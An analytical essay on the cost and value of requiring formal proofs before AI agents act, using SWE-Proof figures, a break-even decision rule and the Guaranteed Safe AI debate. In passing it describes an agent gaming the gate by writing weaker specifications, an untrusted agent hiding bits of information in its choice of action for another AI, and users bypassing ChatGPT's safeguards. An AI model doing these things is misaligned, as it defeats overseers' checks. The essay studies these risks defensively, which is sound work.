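Suppose a specification, program and proof cost *g* to generate and *a* to audit, and a share *f* of the specifications pass the audit. If people discard the rest, each usable result costs (*g* + *a*)/*f* on average.

Suppose *g* is $1.20, Opus 5.5's median cost per theorem on VeriContest, and an audit costs $20, for 15 minutes of an expert's time at $80 an hour.

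| Assumption | Cost per usable result |
|---|---|
| Every specification passes | $21.20 |
| 40 percent pass | $53.00 |
| 40 percent pass, and generation costs half as much | $51.50 |
| 80 percent pass | $26.50 |

A pass rate of 40 percent is slightly higher than the rate SWE-Proof's audit found for specifications written alongside fixes. At 40 percent, halving the cost of generation saves only 3 percent of the total cost, while doubling the share of faithful specifications saves half. Correcting a rejected specification could be cheaper than starting again, but someone would still have to check the correction.

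Models can do some of the auditing. If 60 of 100 specifications were faulty and claimcheck performed as well as it did on the Dafny test, it would pass about 37 of the 40 sound specifications and 3 of the faulty ones. Experts would then read 40 specifications instead of 100, and the cost per usable result would fall from $53 to about $25, plus the cost of the model calls. But real specifications are longer and harder to judge than textbook contracts. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures. At that rate, 15 of the 60 faulty specifications would reach the experts.

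Making proofs easier to produce helps with an audit only when a proof can answer the question, such as whether a specification allows more than one output or whether two specifications are equivalent. A person still needs just as long to compare a specification with what they wanted. If a team uses the saved effort to generate ten times as many verified programs, it will have ten times as many specifications to read.

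## What the numbers imply for requiring proofs of AI actions

People ask AI agents to send messages, change the settings of live systems and spend money, as well as fix bugs. A proof gate could in principle cover these actions too. Whether it would be worth using depends on how many good actions it blocks, how many bad ones it lets through, and how much harm the bad ones do.

### An untrusted proposer and a safe default

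*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent built around such a gate. Its *suggester* is intelligent but not fully trusted, and another part only checks proofs. A *fallback policy* assigns a default action to every observation the agent might make.

After an observation *o*, the suggester may propose an action *x* with a formal proof that

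EU(*o*, *x*) ≥ EU(*o*, *d*)

Here *d* is the default action for that observation, and EU is expected utility, a number from 0 to 1 measuring how good the results should be on average. The agent takes action *x* if it has a valid proof and *d* otherwise. It never has to calculate either utility, because the proof works from the definition of EU.

If everything the proof system can prove is true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is. The fallback can be to do nothing, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unlikely to destroy the world. But EU contains the agent's whole model of its environment, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. The guarantee is also about averages, so an action with a small chance of disaster can pass if its expected benefits are large enough.

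The suggester's best ideas may go unused because it can't prove that they are good. Fallenstein and Soares show that this can happen even to an action that looks plainly safe. Suppose the proposed action is to replace the agent with a new version that uses the same checker and axioms. To justify the change, the agent has to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about itself, so the agent can't approve its own successor. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

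Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs can be trusted makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. One partial solution gives each new version weaker axioms than the last, but then the agent can rewrite itself only a fixed number of times.

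The loss from rejected ideas is easy to overstate, because the gate can be useful without accepting the best action. Suppose the default is worth 0.5, the best action is worth 0.9 but has no proof, and a third action is worth 0.7 and has one. The agent takes the third action and loses 0.2 relative to the best one, instead of the 0.4 it would lose by taking the default.

### A decision rule for one action

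A simple model shows when a gate is worth using. It needs eight quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Share of actions that are right without a gate |
| *s* | Share of proposed actions that the gate accepts |
| *t* | Share of accepted actions that are right |
| *g* | Gain from a right action |
| *h* | Harm from a wrong action |
| *f* | Value of the fallback when the gate rejects an action |
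| *c* | Cost of an attempt without a gate |
| *r* | Effort ratio: the cost with a gate divided by the cost without one |

Without a gate, the average value of an attempt is

*a*·*g* − (1 − *a*)·*h* − *c*

With a gate, it is

*s*·*t*·*g* − *s*·(1 − *t*)·*h* + (1 − *s*)·*f* − *r*·*c*

Setting the two equal and solving for *h* gives the harm at which the gate breaks even:

*h*\* = [(*a* − *s*·*t*)·*g* − (1 − *s*)·*f* + (*r* − 1)·*c*] / [(1 − *a*) − *s*·(1 − *t*)]

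The top line is the value of the right actions lost to the gate plus the extra effort, minus the value of the fallback. The bottom line is the amount by which the gate reduces the share of attempts that end in a wrong action. If the bottom line is zero or negative, wrong actions are at least as common with the gate as without it, so greater harm from them is no reason to use it. If the bottom line is positive and the top line is negative, the gate is worth using even when wrong actions do no harm.

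The rule treats all wrong actions as equally harmful, which can understate the value of a gate. A specification might cover only the worst outcomes, such as deleting backups, and still prevent most of the damage.

### The rule applied to SWE-Proof

The benchmark by Ma and colleagues supplies most of these numbers for software fixes. Without proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of the issues at about $1.10 per attempt. With a supplied specification and a proof in Nagini, it resolved 95.0 percent at about $1.94, so *r* is about 1.8. A rejected patch leaves the bug in place, so *f* is zero.

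The 95.0 percent is the product *s*·*t*, because an issue counted only if the gate accepted the patch and the patch passed the hidden tests. The separate values of *s* and *t* are unknown. They could be anywhere from the gate accepting 95 percent of the patches, with all of those right, to it accepting every patch, with 5 percent wrong.

With these figures, the formula's numerator is $0.84 − 0.10*g*. It is negative when a fix is worth more than $8.40, so for those fixes the gate would be worth its cost even if wrong patches were harmless.

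That result is too favourable because it leaves out the cost of producing the specification. Suppose a correct specification costs $50 and a correct fix is worth $100. The numerator is then $40.84, and the denominator is between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on how many wrong patches the gate accepts. The break-even point is therefore between $272 and $408 of damage per wrong patch, or roughly three to four times the value of a correct one.

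The comparison also credits the gate with the benefit of the information in the specification. Opus 4.8 resolved 97.8 percent of the issues when it received requirements in structured English and no verifier. Compared with that baseline, the gate loses 2.8 points of right fixes, and it prevents errors only if it accepts wrong patches on fewer than 2.2 percent of issues. If it accepted no wrong patches, it would break even when a wrong patch did about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one did good, before any extra cost. If it accepted more than 97.2 percent of all patches, it would prevent no errors, so no amount of harm from wrong patches would justify it.

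All these calculations count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests. After the audit for errors that those tests miss, the success rate with English requirements was 80.0 percent. The audit did not cover patches with proofs. If all of those patches passed it, the gate's figure would remain 95 percent, well above the rate with English requirements. If they failed it as often as the unaided patches did, the figure would fall to about 65 percent, well below that rate.

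### When the agent writes the specification

The easier case is when the specification is supplied. For most actions, the agent would have to write its own specification of what counts as acceptable, and *t* is then largely unmeasured because it depends on what that specification leaves out.

The value of *t* is not a fixed property of the model either, because an agent that is rewarded for getting past the gate can lower it by writing weaker specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a related danger in using measurable substitutes for a vague concept such as harm. A substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

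Auditing the specifications makes an estimate possible. In four runs with Nagini, Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for 2,000 attempts, and a stronger model's audit passed about 728 of them. Of the patches that came with those 728, 711 passed the hidden tests. A gate that included the audit would therefore have had an *s* of about 36 percent and a *t* of about 98 percent. If costs are ignored and the fallback is worth nothing, the best choice depends on the harm as follows:

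| Harm from a wrong action | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 3.5 times the gain | Act without a gate |
| 3.5 to 42 times the gain | Use the gate |
| More than 42 times the gain | Do not act |

Below the lower limit, the correct patches that the gate rejects are worth more than the errors it prevents. Above the upper limit, the harm from the 17 wrong patches it accepts outweighs the benefit of the 711 correct ones.

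A better fallback changes both limits. Suppose an engineer handles whatever the gate rejects, at a net value of half the gain from a correct action. Rejections then waste less, so the gate becomes worthwhile once the harm from a wrong action reaches about 1.2 times that gain. Above about 20 times, it is better to send everything to the engineer.

The lower limit also depends on errors that the hidden tests miss. Only 58.2 percent of the unaided patches passed the audit for such errors. If all 711 would have passed it, the gate would be worth using from about 0.6 times the gain.

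### Why more attempts may not help

An agent whose proof fails can try again, but the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, overstates the benefit when failures have a common cause. Suppose an agent can always prove half of its actions and can never prove the rest. A single try succeeds half the time, and the formula gives a 97 percent chance of success within five tries, but the actual success rate is still 50 percent.

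SWE-Proof has a clear example of failures with a shared cause. Ma and colleagues tried to build proof tasks from 266 larger issues, and 22 of them failed under all three verifiers. If each verifier had failed on a random 22 issues, the expected number failing under all three would be about 0.15. These 22 failed because preconditions and postconditions could not describe what the patch changed. Most of the patches only renamed or moved code. Switching verifiers or trying again would not help with such issues.

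Allowing more attempts can also make the gate less safe. Suppose no right action has a proof, but each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of getting a wrong action through a gap in the specification. The chance that a wrong action gets through within 50 attempts is then 64 percent. Limiting attempts therefore reduces this risk as well as saving tokens.

Adding checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in *n*² cases. If two judges each miss a quarter of faulty specifications independently, about 6 percent will get past both. If the judges are copies of one model and overlook the same faults, 25 percent will still get past both.

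### How other actions differ from programs

A Dafny program has an exact meaning, so the verifier can determine from the text what each line does. But most AI actions have effects outside the computer, and a proof about those effects needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of what an action would cause. A payment agent could prove from its software alone that a transfer is below a limit, but to prove that the money will reach the right person, it would need a model of banks, account records and fraud.

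Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is trained on data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Higher levels include models that human experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. A model can't be complete, especially when the agent is part of what it describes. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, a full model would have to include every detail of the agent, and so be as big as the whole agent.

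Errors in the model accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. To guarantee 99 percent over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

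A model does not have to be exact to support a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues for *sound overapproximation*, which means that the model allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that it won't reach 60, where overheating starts.

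A more cautious model accepts fewer wrong actions but also rejects more right ones, which lowers *s*. For example, Ammann suggests ruling out dangerous viruses by checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. That would be far easier than simulating a whole body, but it would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

#### The cost of a proof for every action

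A proof about a program covers every later run, so its cost per use soon becomes negligible, whereas a proof about a single action covers only that action. In SWE-Proof, writing a specification and a proof added about $1.30 per issue. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would cost an extra $1,300 a day, not including the cost of auditing the specifications.

Proving something once about a filter that all actions must pass through often takes less work than proving something about each action. For example, a team could verify a small program that blocks any payment above a limit, so the agent would not need a proof for each payment. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar reduction in work across AI systems, because people could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new system but would have to redo thorough testing. A filter works for rules that stay the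 same from one action to the next, but not for judging whether a particular payment is a good idea.

Long plans could take disproportionate effort to prove. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data, some of it about seL4, that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. If the same were true of plans, one ten times as long would take 100 times the effort to prove. Splitting it into ten parts with separate proofs would reduce that to ten times the effort, but someone would have to specify what each part must guarantee to the next.

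#### Deadlines

Many actions also have a deadline. Nagini took an average of 26 seconds to check one of SWE-Proof's finished files, Lean about 10 and Velvet 6. Those times are acceptable for a bug fix, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres in the 6 seconds Velvet needs. Finding a proof takes longer than checking it. When the agent wrote its own specification and proof, an attempt lasted about two minutes longer.

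Doing nothing may not be a safe default either, so *f* in the decision rule can be negative. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a moving self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

Ammann describes a design that makes the proof easier. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The proof only has to show that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which the cautious controller can recover, rather than that the advanced controller is always safe. If that proof fails, the cautious controller takes over. This design suits machines that already have a well-understood cautious controller. It is harder to apply to an agent that sends an email, because no later step can recall the email.

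#### Choosing actions that are easier to prove

An agent can also look for an action that is easier to justify, just as coding agents sometimes choose simpler algorithms. To free up disk space, it could move old files to an archive instead of deleting them, and prove only that every file still exists. Reversible actions are good candidates because less has to be proved about the future. If most tasks have an acceptable action that is easier to justify, a gate will reject far fewer tasks than a test of the agent's first ideas would suggest. SWE-Proof cannot show how common such alternatives are, because its hidden tests often require one particular behaviour.

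This freedom is risky when the agent is untrustworthy. If 1,024 different actions all meet the specification, the agent's choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information, perhaps to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, as Djinnlang does for a program's outputs. The agent can then only give the correct answer or decline to answer. But few everyday tasks have exactly one acceptable solution, so this rule would greatly reduce *s*. Ammann also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

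### The dispute over requiring proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case for requiring proofs. It argues that an AI can't prove a false theorem however intelligent it becomes, so people could demand safety proofs for its recommended actions without understanding or trusting it. Checking a proof takes little effort, and the checker for one proof language, Metamath, is 300 lines of Python. Under this proposal, an AI would be allowed to write the program and the proof but never the checker, and computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a valid proof.

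They accept that this could be enormously expensive, and ask whether ensuring human survival would be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. When the possible harm is human extinction, the cost of proofs and the loss of good actions become almost irrelevant in the decision rule. The gate is then better than acting freely as long as it lets through fewer wrong actions.

But the gate also has to beat not acting at all. If costs are ignored and the fallback is worth nothing, accepted actions are worthwhile on average only if

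1 − *t* < *g* / (*g* + *h*)

If the harm from a wrong action is a million times the gain from a right one, fewer than about one accepted action in a million can be allowed to be wrong. In the SWE-Proof runs with audited specifications, the error rate was about one in 43. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate below one in a million, since 95 percent confidence would require about three million accepted actions without an error. For catastrophic risks, most of the confidence has to come from knowing that the specification and the world model are right, and success rates on programming tasks provide little of that confidence.

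Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proofs are unavoidable. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is a good answer to the worry that safe actions might be unprovable in principle, at least for a fully described computer, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the proof in time. A memory of only 64 bytes has about 10^154 possible states, far too many to check one at a time.

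The argument is weaker for actions in the physical world, where any description is incomplete. An action may lack a proof only because the description allows something that could never happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a more moderate case for high-assurance, quantitative guarantees, which can be limits on the probability of harm instead of absolute proofs. They argue mainly that tests can't provide such guarantees for powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. But engineers could test that theory against the behaviour of many bridges, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people and institutions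 respond to an AI's actions.

The critic Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, objects that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof could not show that a transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover rough approximations over short periods at best. He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

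Supporters of the approach accept part of this. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but points out that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to identify the machine, and a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious policy when they differ.

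A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* found the monitor a good idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This shows that the proof's guarantee holds only if the model is right, but such a guarantee can still be useful. The monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, though it may detect an error only after the damage is done. The commenter also doubted that anyone could build sound overapproximations precise enough to be useful. This objection is more serious, because a model that allows for every possible disaster would lead the gate to reject everything.

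The two sides disagree less about where proofs would work. Ammann thinks the approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Verified software for critical infrastructure is one of the approach's most promising uses, and much of the evidence from programming applies directly to such software.

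Commentators disagree about how much such uses would achieve. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but considers it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the requirements of soundness and uniqueness. In the decision rule, that fraction limits *s* across the whole economy. If it is small, companies will be tempted to leave the gate out. Even good verified software can go largely unused. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified version of a common internet encryption protocol that took ten years to develop but has had little use, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to work with it.

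*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) supports the case for proofs with the pooled success rates from *A benchmark for vericoding*. Those rates are weak evidence about actions, because every task came with a formal specification and none required a world model. For an agent that has to specify its own actions, a more relevant figure is the share of Opus 4.8's own specifications that passed the audit, which was 36 percent. Even that figure comes from software, where the effects of an action are unusually easy to describe.
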